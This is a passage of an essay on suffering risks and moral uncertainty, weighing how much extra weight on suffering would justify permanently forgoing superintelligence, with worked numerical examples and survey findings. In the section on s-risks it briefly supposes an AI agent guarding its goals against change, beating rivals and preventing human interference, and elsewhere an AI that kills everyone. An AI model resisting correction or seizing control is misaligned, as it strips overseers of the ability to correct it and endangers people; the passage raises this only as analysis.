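# Suffering Risk and Moral Uncertainty: How Much Weight on Suffering Would Justify Forgoing Superintelligence?

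## The choice, the moral views and two ways of mixing them

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that would outperform people at virtually every kind of mental work, including designing better AI. People who think about the very long run disagree about whether anyone should build it, partly for moral reasons. Two people who accept the same odds of a flourishing future and of a horrific one can still disagree about building it, because one of them thinks suffering counts for more than happiness.

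Classical utilitarianism is the view that value is total happiness minus total suffering, with equal weight on each. Classical utilitarians usually think forgoing superintelligence would be an enormous loss, because it might mean losing a future full of flourishing minds. Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering special priority over creating happiness or other goods, and people who hold them may prefer that nobody ever build superintelligence. Many people are drawn to both kinds of view. For them, the question is how heavily suffering has to count, or how confident they must be in a view that counts it heavily, before forgoing superintelligence becomes the better choice.

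Relinquishment means forgoing superintelligence permanently. Someone who wants a twenty-year pause while engineers work on safety still wants it built. In late 2026, politicians and companies are arguing over both policies. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills for a ban in the United States and the United Kingdom. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, would outlaw superintelligence but pause other advanced AI only until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers to go slower and more carefully. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), he wants mandatory testing and a "speed limit" to stop AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.

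### Suffering risks

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering that is vast even on the scale of the long-term future. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* defines s-risks slightly more loosely, as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". A terrible war on Earth would not cause enough suffering to meet either definition. A civilization that had spread across many star systems, or that ran enormous numbers of digital minds, could contain enough if a good share of its minds lived in misery.

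The guide sorts the possible causes by whether anyone intends the harm. Incidental s-risks are by-products of some other goal. A civilization might exploit minds to run large computations, simulate evolution in such detail that the simulated animals feel pain, or carry wildlife to other planets without considering the animals' welfare. Agential s-risks involve intent. For example, a sadistic or vengeful ruler could acquire powerful technology, or an AI system could create suffering deliberately. Natural s-risks occur without anyone causing them, much as wild animals already starve and fall ill on Earth, and a future civilization might never prioritize intervening.

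Factory farming is probably the best precedent, and it is of the incidental kind. It grew because it was a cheap way to produce something people wanted, not because anyone set out to hurt animals. By the Center on Long-Term Risk's figures, the number of land animals killed for meat rose from at least 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020.

Superintelligence raises the stakes because software is easy to copy, so an AI system could pursue a goal on a scale that no human workforce could reach, whether or not this hurt anyone. An AI agent with settled goals would also have reason to protect them from change, because a successor with different goals would do worse by the agent's current standards. If such an agent beat its rivals and prevented human interference, its goals could shape events for a very long time. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, making AI do what people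 intend is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks. For example, it would not be enough if a cruel ruler controlled a perfectly obedient superintelligence.

The same guide rates the worst s-risks as much less likely than human extinction. Much also depends on whether digital minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute. If they can't, the worst outcomes would contain less suffering, but the best would also contain less happiness, since much of the astronomical happiness that classical utilitarians hope for would be in digital minds.

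### Classical utilitarianism and its suffering-focused rivals

For a classical utilitarian, enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering, and it doesn't matter whose happiness it is. Suffering-focused views depart from this to very different degrees. Most of them leave room for other values, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) points out, so a person can hold one and still care about joy, love and achievement. The standard classification comes from an opponent, the philosopher Toby Ord. In his essay, *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord distinguishes four forms by how far suffering comes before happiness:

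- On an absolute view, only suffering counts. Happiness is worth having only where it keeps suffering down.
- On a strict lexical view, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, even a pinprick. In practice it only breaks ties.
- On a lexical-threshold view, happiness can outweigh minor suffering, but there is some amount or intensity of suffering that no quantity of happiness can outweigh.
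- On a weighted view, which Ord calls "weak", suffering always has a price in happiness, and the price is high. In the simplest version a unit of suffering counts *w* times as much as a unit of happiness, for some finite *w*. Setting *w* to 1 gives classical utilitarianism back.

The term "lexical view" on its own covers both the strict and the threshold form. For superintelligence, the main distinction is between lexical and weighted views. On a weighted view, enough happiness would always justify building superintelligence, but on a lexical view no amount would if the suffering at stake is of the kind that nothing outweighs.

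Some people focus on suffering without holding any of these views. Ord describes classical utilitarians who work on relieving misery because it is often the cheapest way to do good. That is a belief about the world, so they could still fully support building superintelligence if the forecast were good enough.

Ord thinks all four views fail. Against the absolute view, he imagines a utopia whose inhabitants are about to lose nearly everything and be left with bland music and potatoes. Nobody would suffer, so the absolute view implies that it makes no difference whether someone prevents the loss. Against the strict lexical view, he imagines that one of the utopians is about to be pricked by a thorn in the garden. The view requires wrecking the whole utopia if that would prevent the prick. These implications are hard to accept, but few people who give suffering priority need to defend either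 view, because they can hold one of the other two.

His argument against the threshold view starts with a million people in extreme agony. He then lowers the intensity by a barely detectable amount. Unless that tiny change makes an infinite difference, the first situation is only finitely many times worse than the second. He repeats this until the million people have nothing worse than a pinprick each, then removes the pinpricks one by one until only one person has one. Each step makes a finite difference and there are finitely many steps, so the original agony is only finitely many times as bad as one pinprick. People who hold the threshold view agree that some amount of happiness, perhaps a happy year of life, outweighs a pinprick, so enough happiness should also outweigh the agony.

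A defender has to put a break somewhere in the chain to escape this argument. Either two almost identical intensities of pain differ infinitely in badness, or one extra pinprick makes things infinitely worse, or happiness reaches a ceiling beyond which more adds nothing important. Ord finds all of these odd but concedes that a person might accept one. Plenty of people would, because the opposing intuition is strong. The Center on Long-Term Risk starts from the thought that torture-level suffering is so bad that no other experience can counterbalance it, and a break in the scale may seem easier to accept than denying that.

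The weighted view has a different problem, which affects any attempt to put numbers on this choice. Saying that suffering counts ten times as much as happiness presupposes a unit of each, and there is no natural one. Ord sees two ways to put both on one scale. If the scale measures moral importance, a unit of suffering matters as much as a unit of happiness by definition, and the view becomes classical utilitarianism. If it measures how much an experience adds to or takes from a person's own wellbeing, the view makes sense but faces what Ord considers his main objection. Suppose everyone would gladly accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness. With any *w* above 2, the trade counts as morally bad, even though it leaves everyone better off.

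A decent reply to this objection draws on a comparison from the Center on Long-Term Risk. One person crosses hot sand barefoot to reach the water, while another, at the controls of a supercomputer, can create some separate moments of burned feet and many more separate moments of pleasant swimming. Crossing the sand is clearly fine, but running the computer is much less clearly so, because the minds that burn never get to swim. Ord's trades take place within each person's life, whereas most of the suffering and most of the happiness in a future with superintelligence would probably belong to different beings. So the objection counts against a weight on suffering that applies everywhere, but much less against one that applies only when some beings suffer for the pleasure of others. Simon Knutsson (2016) goes further and argues that Ord's essay is a poor guide to the subject, because it makes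 strong claims without pointing readers to the published work that challenges them.

The problem of units remains. We can solve it by defining one unit of happiness as the amount that, on the classical utilitarian view, exactly makes up for one unit of suffering. The weight *w* then measures how far someone else's view departs from the classical utilitarian's.

Here, "common-sense view" means the loose mix of judgments that most people bring to such questions. On this view, happiness and suffering both matter, as do rights and duties, with no fixed exchange rate between them.

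### One mixed theory, or doubt between theories

Two people who say "I care about happiness, but I care about suffering more" might both call their position mixed and mean different things. Anna is sure of a single moral theory, on which suffering counts ten times as much as happiness. Ben suspects that classical utilitarianism, which weighs the two equally, is right, but he gives some credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) to a theory on which suffering counts a thousand times as much.

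Ben faces moral uncertainty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles rather than about the facts that bear on a moral choice. Ben could know every fact about the future, including how likely a superintelligence is to run miserable simulations, and still be torn over the moral question of whether somebody else's joy could ever make up for the misery.

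An example in the encyclopedia shows how the two states of mind relate. Suppose someone is unsure between a theory on which only welfare matters and one on which beauty matters too. We can redescribe this person as certain that welfare has value and unsure whether beauty does. It is then natural to give welfare the same value in both theories, and the person can act much like someone who is sure of a single theory with a modest weight on beauty. If every case were like this, the difference between Anna and Ben would hardly matter.

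Ben's case is harder. His two theories agree that happiness is good and suffering is bad, and disagree only about the ratio. If happiness is worth the same on both, the second theory makes suffering a thousand times worse than he thought, but if suffering is equally bad on both, the second theory makes happiness a thousand times less important than he thought. To decide between these, Ben needs an intertheoretic comparison, a claim about how a unit of value in one theory compares with a unit in another, and neither theory includes one. Anna doesn't need one because her exchange rate is already part of her theory.

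Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden have each argued that what a person ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, whatever that person believes about morality. On their view, if classical utilitarianism is true, Ben should follow it even if he doubts it. This may be right about one sense of "ought", but it doesn't help Ben, who has to choose without knowing which theory is true.

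The simplest rule he could use is to follow whichever theory he finds most likely. One problem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that with 51 percent confidence in one theory he would ignore the other completely, even if an act was only slightly beneficial under the first and an atrocity under the second. The result also depends on how he counts theories. Say he gives 30 percent to classical utilitarianism and spreads the other 70 percent evenly over a hundred versions of the weighted view, each with its own *w*. Classical utilitarianism is then by far the theory he finds most likely, although he is 70 percent confident that it is false.

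Three methods are meant to give every theory some influence. To maximize expected choiceworthiness, Ben averages the values that the theories assign to each option, weighting each theory by his credence in it, and takes the option with the highest average. Under variance normalization, he first rescales the values so that every theory's values have the same variance across the options, then averages them in the same way. In a moral parliament, he instead imagines delegates for each theory, in proportion to his credence in it, who bargain and vote.

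### An example with three options

To compare these methods, suppose humanity has three options, with the following invented values for expected happiness and expected suffering. The last two columns show each option's score under classical utilitarianism and under a weighted view with *w* = 1,000.

| Option | Expected happiness | Expected suffering | Classical utilitarianism | Suffering weighed 1,000 to 1 |
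|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 10 | 90 | −9,900 |
| Build later with safeguards | 80 | 1 | 79 | −920 |
| Forgo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers only illustrate the structure of the problem and are not estimates. Real estimates of how good or bad the future will be vary enormously. The weight of 1,000 is deliberately high so that the two views conflict strongly.

"Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The 10 units of suffering from building now could be a certainty of 10 units, or a 1 percent chance of 1,000 units and otherwise none. Both cases count the same under either view. The zeros for forgoing are a baseline. Life would go on without superintelligence, with its pleasures and miseries, and the other rows count only what building would add. The figures leave out the real possibility that superintelligence would relieve suffering that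 would otherwise continue. Anyone who expects this would need a lower figure for suffering, perhaps a negative one.

The scores come from subtraction. Building now gives the classical utilitarian 100 − 10 = 90, while the person with the steep weight gets 100 − (1,000 × 10) = −9,900. The two rank the options in opposite orders, with building later in the middle for both. They disagree much less about safeguards than about relinquishment. Moving from building now to building later lowers the classical utilitarian's score from 90 to 79 and removes more than nine tenths of the harm as the other person counts it. Moving from building later to forgoing superintelligence takes away the classical utilitarian's remaining 79 units.

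An absolute view and a strict lexical view both rank forgoing first in this example, since it is the only option that adds no suffering. On a lexical-threshold view, the ranking depends on whether the suffering is bad enough to cross the threshold. The table doesn't show that, because one unit of expected suffering might be many mild headaches or a tiny chance of mass torture.

The gap between safeguards and relinquishment also limits a popular argument about moral uncertainty. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that reducing s-risks is an unusually safe choice for people unsure of their ethics, because most moral views hold that severe suffering is worth preventing, even where they differ about what is good. That is a fair reason to prefer building later to building now. It is a much weaker reason for relinquishment, which would give up 80 units of happiness to prevent the last unit of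 suffering, because the two views differ on whether that is worth it.

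## How much extra weight on suffering tips the balance

Anna, who is certain that suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, needs only a forecast and some arithmetic. Let H be the expected happiness that building superintelligence would add, compared with forgoing it, and let S be the expected suffering it would add. On her view building is worth H − *w*S, with *w* = 10, and forgoing is worth zero. Forgoing wins when *w*S is larger than H, which is the same as

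*w* > H / S.

The right-hand side is the happiness-to-suffering ratio, R. A person who is sure of one weighted view should therefore prefer relinquishment if *w* is greater than R, and want superintelligence built if *w* is less than R. Classical utilitarians, with a *w* of 1, would forgo it only if they expected more suffering than happiness. Two people who share Anna's weight can reach opposite conclusions if one expects 50 units of happiness for each unit of suffering and the other expects 5.

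It's easy to get R wrong by picturing only the most likely future. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance of a future with 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and a 1 percent chance of one with no happiness and 1,000 units of suffering. In the likely future, the ratio of happiness to suffering is 100. But across both futures, expected happiness is 99 and expected suffering is about 11, so R is about 9 and Anna should forgo superintelligence.

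### When the forgone world contains suffering too

Since life would go on without superintelligence, H and S measure the difference between two worlds, and forgoing wins when

*w* > extra happiness from building / extra suffering from building.

Suppose the world without superintelligence would contain 30 units of happiness and 15 of suffering over its whole history, and the world with it would contain 130 and 25. Superintelligence then adds 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, so the threshold is 10. Anna is indifferent because that is the weight she gives suffering. Using only the totals for the second world would give a ratio of 5.2 and wrongly imply that she should forgo superintelligence.

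This threshold applies only if building adds both happiness and suffering. There are three other possibilities.

| What building brings, compared with forgoing | Who should prefer to forgo |
|---|---|
| More happiness, more suffering | Anyone with *w* above extra happiness / extra suffering |
| More happiness, less suffering | Nobody, at any weight |
| Less happiness, more suffering | Everybody, at any weight |
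| Less happiness, less suffering | Anyone with *w* below lost happiness / prevented suffering |

An AI that painlessly killed everyone and then created no minds of its own would belong in the last row, where a heavy weight on suffering is a reason to build. In the second row, even someone who cares only about minimizing suffering should want superintelligence. A case could fall in this row even with some risk of disaster. Take the world with 15 units of suffering again, and suppose that superintelligence would probably cure diseases, end factory farming and leave only 2 units, but might instead go wrong and produce 2,000. If *p* is the chance that it goes wrong, expected suffering is 2(1 − *p*) + 2,000*p*. This is less than 15 when *p* is below about 0.65 percent, so a pure suffering-minimizer should build only if the risk is lower than that.

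Much of the argument about how superintelligence would affect suffering comes from people asking whether it is good to prevent human extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, estimate that there are 10,000 vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders for every human. If most of those lives are bad, a superintelligence that helped wild animals could prevent a great deal of suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote a long reply to them, agrees that wild animals are one of the best reasons for a suffering-focused person to want humanity to survive. But he doubts that people would help wild animals even when it became convenient, since many environmentalists would object, and he worries that people would create more of them. A one-in-a-million chance of spreading or simulating wildlife on the scale of a million Earths adds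 about one Earth's worth of expected wild-animal suffering.

If humanity stays on Earth, others might settle the space it leaves empty. Let *p* be the probability that they would do so if humans died out, and *x* how many times worse their settlement would be than ours. According to DiGiovanni, a person who thinks human settlement would be bad overall should still prefer it to extinction if *x* is greater than 1/*p*. If *p* is 20 percent, the others' settlement would have to be more than five times worse. DiGiovanni sees no solid evidence that it would be, and adds that latecomers would reach less of the universe. The same arithmetic applies to forgoing superintelligence only to the extent that forgoing it would keep humanity on Earth.

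### The example with three options

In the example from the previous section, building now adds 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and building later with safeguards adds 80 and 1. If building now and forgoing were the only options, forgoing would be better for anyone with a *w* above 10. With the safeguarded option included, building now is best only when *w* is below 20/9, or about 2.2, the point where 100 − 10*w* = 80 − *w*. Building later with safeguards is best from there up to a *w* of 80, the point where 80 − *w* = 0, and forgoing is best only above 80.

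| Weight on suffering (*w*) | Build now | Build later with safeguards | Forgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 79 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 75 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 50 | −400 | 30 | 0 |
| 100 | −900 | −20 | 0 |

Anna is indifferent between building superintelligence now and forgoing it, but she clearly favors building it with safeguards. A fairly small extra weight on suffering is enough to justify caution, but giving up superintelligence altogether requires a very large one.

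The threshold of 80 assumes that people who choose the safeguarded plan stick to it. If there is a 10 percent chance that a rival builds now anyway, the plan's expected happiness is 82 and its expected suffering is 1.9, and the threshold for forgoing falls to about 43. With a 50 percent chance, it falls to about 16. But a permanent ban could fail in the same way. If both plans have the same 10 percent chance of ending with somebody building now, the safeguarded plan adds 72 units of happiness and 0.9 of suffering compared with the ban, and the threshold is back at 80. Supporters of relinquishment therefore need a reason to think that a ban would be more likely to hold than the safeguards.

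### The N-ratio, the E-ratio and Gloor's threshold

Althaus, in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, makes the same comparison to choose between ways of improving the long-term future. A person's N-ratio (normative ratio of bads to goods) is how many times more important they think it is to reduce bad things than to increase good ones, so it corresponds to *w*. Their E-ratio is how many times more good than bad they expect the future to contain, so it corresponds to R. The further their E-ratio exceeds their N-ratio, the more they should favor preventing extinction, and the further it falls below, the more they should favor preventing s-risks or making the future better without making it more likely to exist.

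Althaus counts more than happiness and suffering. Most people also value things like love, knowledge and art, and think injustice is bad even if nobody feels it. The E-ratio therefore depends on values as well as forecasts. If the future held plenty of pleasure and plenty of spam emails, a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure and pain could agree on every fact about it with an AI whose goals are many paperclips and few spam emails, and the two would still have opposite E-ratios.

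To find someone's N-ratio, Althaus suggests asking about a new world in which 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia. How many people would have to live in the utopia before you would want to create this world? Someone who answers 10,000 wants 100 flourishing people for each person in agony, while someone who answers "no number is enough" has no finite ratio. The next section covers how people answered survey questions of this kind.

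Lukas Gloor, who has written about priorities for people with suffering-focused values, calls a view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, the people who hold it should mainly work on making bad things less likely. People with an upside-focused view should mainly work on bringing about very good futures. Gloor guessed that a view becomes downside-focused if it treats preventing extreme suffering as roughly 100 times as important as creating the best possible happiness, though he also mentioned 1,000 times to be on the safe side.

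The number is high because Gloor thinks classical utilitarians are right to be optimistic by their own standards. A future civilization would try to bring about very good outcomes, whereas the very worst outcomes would happen only if things went wrong in particular ways. But he guesses that a near-perfect future in space is about 40 times less likely than the whole range of futures in space with much less happiness. Many of these would be mixed. One of Gloor's examples is a vast population in which 99 percent are very well off and 1 percent suffer greatly. He counts that as an s-risk, though a classical utilitarian might be delighted with it. If the happiness and the suffering are equally intense, R is 99, and a person with a *w* of 100 would narrowly reject that future.

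Gloor cautions that the estimate compares the most extreme happiness with the most extreme suffering, and presumably nobody alive has felt either. Many people find suffering much stronger than happiness in human life, but this may be an accident of evolution. An animal that could feel intense pleasure at will would stop looking for food, so natural selection would have favored limits on pleasure more than limits on pain. If so, future technology could close the gap. But the difference may be deeper, and creating even the greatest happiness may never be as urgent as preventing agony. Gloor takes this as a reason for substantial moral uncertainty.

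His threshold also differs from the break-even rule because it concerns what a person should work on, which depends on how easy it is to prevent suffering compared with creating happiness. Someone with an R of 500 and a *w* of 200 should want superintelligence built, but could still sensibly spend a whole career preventing s-risks. Gloor himself expects that work on making AI do what people intend is probably good from a downside-focused view. If a future would be wonderful apart from one source of misery, he wants people to remove the misery and keep the rest, because almost every moral view would welcome that.

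### The dispute over R

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first try to forecast the value of a future in space by extending present trends. Humans mostly seem to find their lives worth living, farmed animals mostly have bad lives, and wild animals are hard to judge but may well have bad lives too. Their model gives a positive total if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but a negative total if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals far more weight. Hardly anyone has a firm opinion about which weighting is right, so this method tells us very little about R.

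Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about motives. Future people and AI systems will have powerful tools for getting what they want. Some will want things we would value on reflection, others will want things we don't care about either way, and very few will want exactly what we think is bad. They are therefore likely to deliberately create more good than bad, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the future's expected value is positive on many views. They accept that people who focus heavily on suffering may not want humanity to settle space, even if the ratio of good to bad were much better than today's.

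DiGiovanni replies that the worst suffering may well be incidental rather than intended. If someone had predicted in 1921 that moral progress would prevent any large rise in the suffering humans cause, factory farming would have proved them badly wrong. Artificial minds would be even stranger to us than chickens. DiGiovanni also thinks the values that are best at spreading will dominate the future, and these could easily favor more life whether or not it is pleasant.

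Another of DiGiovanni's arguments applies to people who think a good life needs many ingredients, such as freedom, friendship, knowledge and contact with reality. On this view, a future has to get all of these right to be very good, but pain alone can make it very bad. Most imperfect futures would then contain a lot of bad and little good, so R could be close to 1 or below it. The argument applies less to someone who thinks pleasure alone is enough for a good life.

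Brauner and Grosse-Holz also assume that future agents will put 40 times as much effort into altruistic aims as into the reverse. DiGiovanni would allow 10 times at most, because many well-meant projects would multiply life and the suffering that comes with it. Lowering the ratio to 10 is enough to reverse Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion that humanity would relieve more suffering elsewhere in the universe than it would cause.

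They disagree less than it may seem. DiGiovanni accepts that human survival probably has positive expected value for utilitarians who care only about happiness and suffering and don't weigh suffering much more heavily. For such people, R is probably above 1. The argument about motives supports that conclusion well, but it can't show that R is above 100. That would require all future suffering, including unintended by-products, to be less than a hundredth of the happiness. People with weights between about 2 and a few hundred therefore most need a better forecast.

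In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) argues that we may know little or nothing about whether the distant future will be good. Well-known estimates of its value assume that lives will be good on average for the next 100 million to 10 billion years, but experts' political forecasts are close to chance after about five years. In the strong form of the claim, our evidence is perfectly balanced between a good future and a bad one. Kruus finds that, if so, preventing existential catastrophes would do less good for the money than certain global health charities.

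Balanced evidence would be even more awkward for supporters of superintelligence. If building it would make the future much larger, and the extra happiness and extra suffering are equal in expectation, then R is 1. Classical utilitarians would be indifferent, and anyone who gave suffering even slightly more weight than happiness should forgo it. But the strong form of this view, that the evidence is balanced, is hard to believe, because people tend to pursue what they like, and this is some evidence about a future they control. The weaker form, that our ignorance is large enough to affect the decision, is much easier to accept, and it counts equally against being sure that R is 5 and being sure that it is 500.

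### What the weight measures

These numbers all use the unit defined in the previous section, which assumes that classical utilitarians know how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering. Knutsson argues that they have the same trouble with this as everyone else, because to give happiness and suffering equal weight, they need to measure both, as a matter of fact, on one scale with a true zero and compare different people on it. If nobody can do that, "suffering counts the same" is just as obscure as "suffering counts ten times as much".

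In a short video, Benthamite suggests measuring happiness and suffering in physical units. One unit of happiness is the happiest brain that could be made from a given number of elementary particles, and one unit of suffering is the most miserable brain that could be made from the same particles. This suits a choice about digital minds rather well, because a future civilization would have to divide its matter and energy between different uses. But nobody knows what either brain would feel like, so it is hard to say how many happy brains would make up for a miserable one.

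The choice of units doesn't affect the verdict, as long as *w* and R use the same ones. If we make the unit of suffering ten times as large, S falls to a tenth of its value and R becomes ten times larger. Each unit of suffering is now ten times as bad, so *w* also becomes ten times larger, and if it was above R it still is. Gloor's 100 compares the extremes of bliss and agony, so it would be a mistake to set it against a forecast that counts ordinary good and bad days.

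Someone who gives suffering extra weight may also count the same conviction twice. Knutsson thinks it plausible that people's values influence their judgments of how much suffering they see. Of two people watching the same patient, the one with the suffering-focused view may judge the pain more severe. That person could then enter a large S for this reason and multiply it by 100 out of the same concern for suffering.

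A single weight may be too simple. Althaus imagines someone who would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for one good hour. No single weight fits both choices. Knutsson describes several alternatives: the badness of suffering could rise faster than its intensity, the value of happiness could level off, or some suffering could be so severe that no amount of happiness makes up for it.

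For someone who gives more weight to more intense suffering, the share of suffering that is extreme matters more than the total. Suppose mild suffering has a weight of 2 and extreme suffering a weight of 1,000. If 1 percent of the one unit of suffering in the safeguarded option is extreme, the average weight is about 12, far below the threshold of 80. If 10 percent is extreme, the average is about 102, and forgoing superintelligence becomes the better choice. The switch comes at roughly 8 percent.

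A ceiling on the value of happiness has a more drastic effect. If the happiness in a future can never be worth more than 50 units, the threshold in the safeguarded option falls only from 80 to 50. But if the same future is a thousand times larger, with 80,000 units of happiness and 1,000 of suffering, the happiness is still worth only 50 and the threshold falls to 0.05. Even a person who gave suffering no extra weight would then have to forgo that future. DiGiovanni points out that someone with this kind of view could welcome more happy lives on Earth but be horrified by a vast future in which most lives are happy.

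Ord suspects that many people who think they put extra weight on suffering really care about helping people who are badly off. To test this, he asks you to choose between sparing a very fortunate person some minor pain and giving some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. If you would rather help the wretched person, or aren't sure, then at least part of your concern is for people who are badly off, whatever form the help takes. Suppose, then, that 8 of the 10 units of suffering from building now would occur in lives that are good overall, and that only the other 2 deserve extra weight. The value of building is then 100 − 8 − 2*w*, and the threshold for forgoing rises from 10 to 46.

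His other suggestion has the opposite effect. You may doubt that creating new happy people is good but still think it is good to make existing people happier. If only 5 of the 80 units of happiness in the safeguarded option would go to people who will exist anyway, and all of the suffering still counts, the threshold drops from 80 to 5. Doubts about creating happy people can therefore matter more than any plausible disagreement about *w*. Gloor similarly expects such views to be downside-focused, unless people already alive have a realistic prospect of enormously long and happy lives.

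### Whether any finite weight is enough

Some people think even a very large *w* is too weak, because enough happiness could still make up for any horror. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius sharpened this worry into the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which two imaginary worlds can illustrate. In the first, 10 billion people have wonderful lives, worth 100 units of happiness each, with no suffering. In the second, 20 billion people have lives of pure misery, with 100 units of suffering each, alongside an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit of happiness each. A classical utilitarian would judge the second world better if it has more than 3 trillion of these barely good lives.

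Giving suffering more weight only raises the number of barely good lives the second world needs to be better. At a *w* of 1,000, it needs more than 2,001 trillion. DiGiovanni sees this as a reason to adopt a stronger view than any finite weight allows. DiGiovanni finds it very plausible that a world where everyone is extremely happy and nobody suffers can't be worse than a world that contains any number of people in pure agony. Every view that gives suffering a finite weight conflicts with this principle.

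The usual defense is that people can't imagine trillions of lives, so they don't feel how much happiness the second world contains. DiGiovanni answers that our intuitions in favor of happiness are suspect too. Evolution would not have favored creatures that found life not worth the pain, and many of the pleasures we accept some pain for also relieve boredom or craving. Neither argument does much to settle the question. The example also combines the doubt that joy can make up for agony with the doubt that trivial pleasures can add up to something great, and someone could have only the second. DiGiovanni replies that a version of the conclusion still holds if the barely good lives contain great joy and nearly as much misery. Still, many people who hope for superintelligence imagine a future full of wonderful lives, and someone can reject the second world without rejecting that future.

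Mogensen's argument in *The weight of suffering* (2022) is more worrying because it starts from claims that many people accept. One is that some number of tortured lives, perhaps 10 billion, is worse than any number of "lousy" lives, which are almost but not quite worth living. Another is that adding good lives to the world always makes it worse overall if enough lousy lives come with them. He also assumes that any two populations can be ranked, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

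The argument then has two steps:

1. Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than some number of lousy lives, say a million. Two tortured lives would then be no worse than two million lousy ones, and so on up to 10 billion tortured lives. But 10 billion tortured lives are worse than any number of lousy ones. So a single tortured life must also be worse than any number of lousy lives.
2. Now take any number of good lives, as good as you like. Some number of lousy lives is enough to make the whole addition bad. One tortured life is worse than all of those lousy lives together. So adding the good lives along with one tortured life makes the world worse.

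This is a lexical-threshold view with the threshold set at a single life of torture. Mogensen doesn't endorse it, and is mainly interested in what we would have to give up to avoid it. Denying that we can always rank two populations doesn't help much. It only weakens the conclusion to the claim that no amount of happiness makes up for some fixed number of tortured lives, such as 10 billion. But he cites an estimate of 10^28 future people, and with that many, the expected number of tortured lives would exceed 10 billion unless each person's chance of having one were below one in a billion billion.

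Anna, like anyone with a finite weight, can avoid this conclusion, but she has to deny the first claim and accept that enough lousy lives would be worse than 10 billion lives of torture. Philosophers call this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, and according to Mogensen, some don't find it repugnant. It seems easier to accept than the claim that one ruined life outweighs any number of wonderful ones. Another option is to deny the second claim and say that some lives are so good that no number of lousy lives could outweigh them. For superintelligence, this would mean that mild discomfort in trillions of simple digital minds could never outweigh the best lives, though torture still might.

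Ord's argument against any threshold of this kind, described in the previous section, moves from agony to a pinprick in tiny steps. Knutsson points out that a threshold can be vague. People can tell who is bald without believing that a single hair makes the difference, and agony could differ from discomfort in the same way. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* objects that Ord assumes ordinary numbers can represent the badness of every experience and be added up, which believers in thresholds deny. These replies make the threshold view coherent, but they don't give anyone who lacks the intuition behind it a reason to adopt it.

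Ord also repeats the best-known objection to negative utilitarianism, raised by R. N. Smart in 1958, that if only suffering matters, it would be right to destroy the world painlessly. Knutsson answers that classical utilitarians have a similar problem, since their view would make it right to kill everyone and replace them with enough happier people. The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that people can give suffering priority and also accept moral rules against killing. In any case, forgoing superintelligence kills nobody, so a person can support it and still be horrified by Smart's example.

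Accepting a threshold wouldn't settle whether to build superintelligence either. Without it, some humans and animals would almost certainly continue to live lives of terrible suffering for as long as the world lasted. Someone who thinks nothing can make up for such a life would compare the two worlds only by how many of these lives each would contain. That person should want superintelligence built if it could be expected to prevent more of them than it caused.

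## What common-sense morality says about trading happiness for suffering

Few people have ever chosen a value for *w*, but most have opinions about particular cases. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments in which 5,776 people in the United States considered such cases. In Study 1a, 474 people imagined a world with 1,000 inhabitants. One group imagined that some inhabitants constantly felt something like falling in love and the rest constantly felt something like being tortured. On average, this group thought that about 75 percent had to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all, or roughly three happy people for every unhappy one. The other group imagined that every inhabitant alternated between the two states, and the average answer was again about 75 percent.

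This doesn't show that most people have a *w* of 3, because they may have felt that torture is more intense than falling in love. A classical utilitarian who thought torture was three times as intense would give the same answer.

Caviola and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in Study 1c. They told 278 people that the good and bad experiences were mild and equally intense, and that anyone who had an hour of each would rate the two hours together as neutral. The average answer fell to about 61 percent, or roughly 1.5 to 1. The most common answer was 51 percent, the answer a classical utilitarian would give. So people probably do give suffering some extra weight, but part of the 3 to 1 ratio seems to come from people picturing the suffering as more intense than the happiness. Study 1c comes closest to measuring *w*, and it gives a low value.

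Averages hide large differences between people's answers. If one person answers 51 percent and another 99 percent, the average is 75 percent, or three happy lives for each miserable one. But the first person wants only about one happy life for each miserable one, and the second wants 99.

People also ask for much more happiness when they have to act. In a pilot study by the same team, 172 people said what mix of happy and unhappy people would make them push a button to create a new world. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, they wanted roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one. An older pilot by the psychologists Rozin and Royzman, which Caviola and colleagues describe, had only 14 participants. All of them refused to press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain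 and another ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure, and none would accept less than 800 minutes of pleasure. When the pleasure went to more people instead of lasting longer, all but one said no number of people would be enough.

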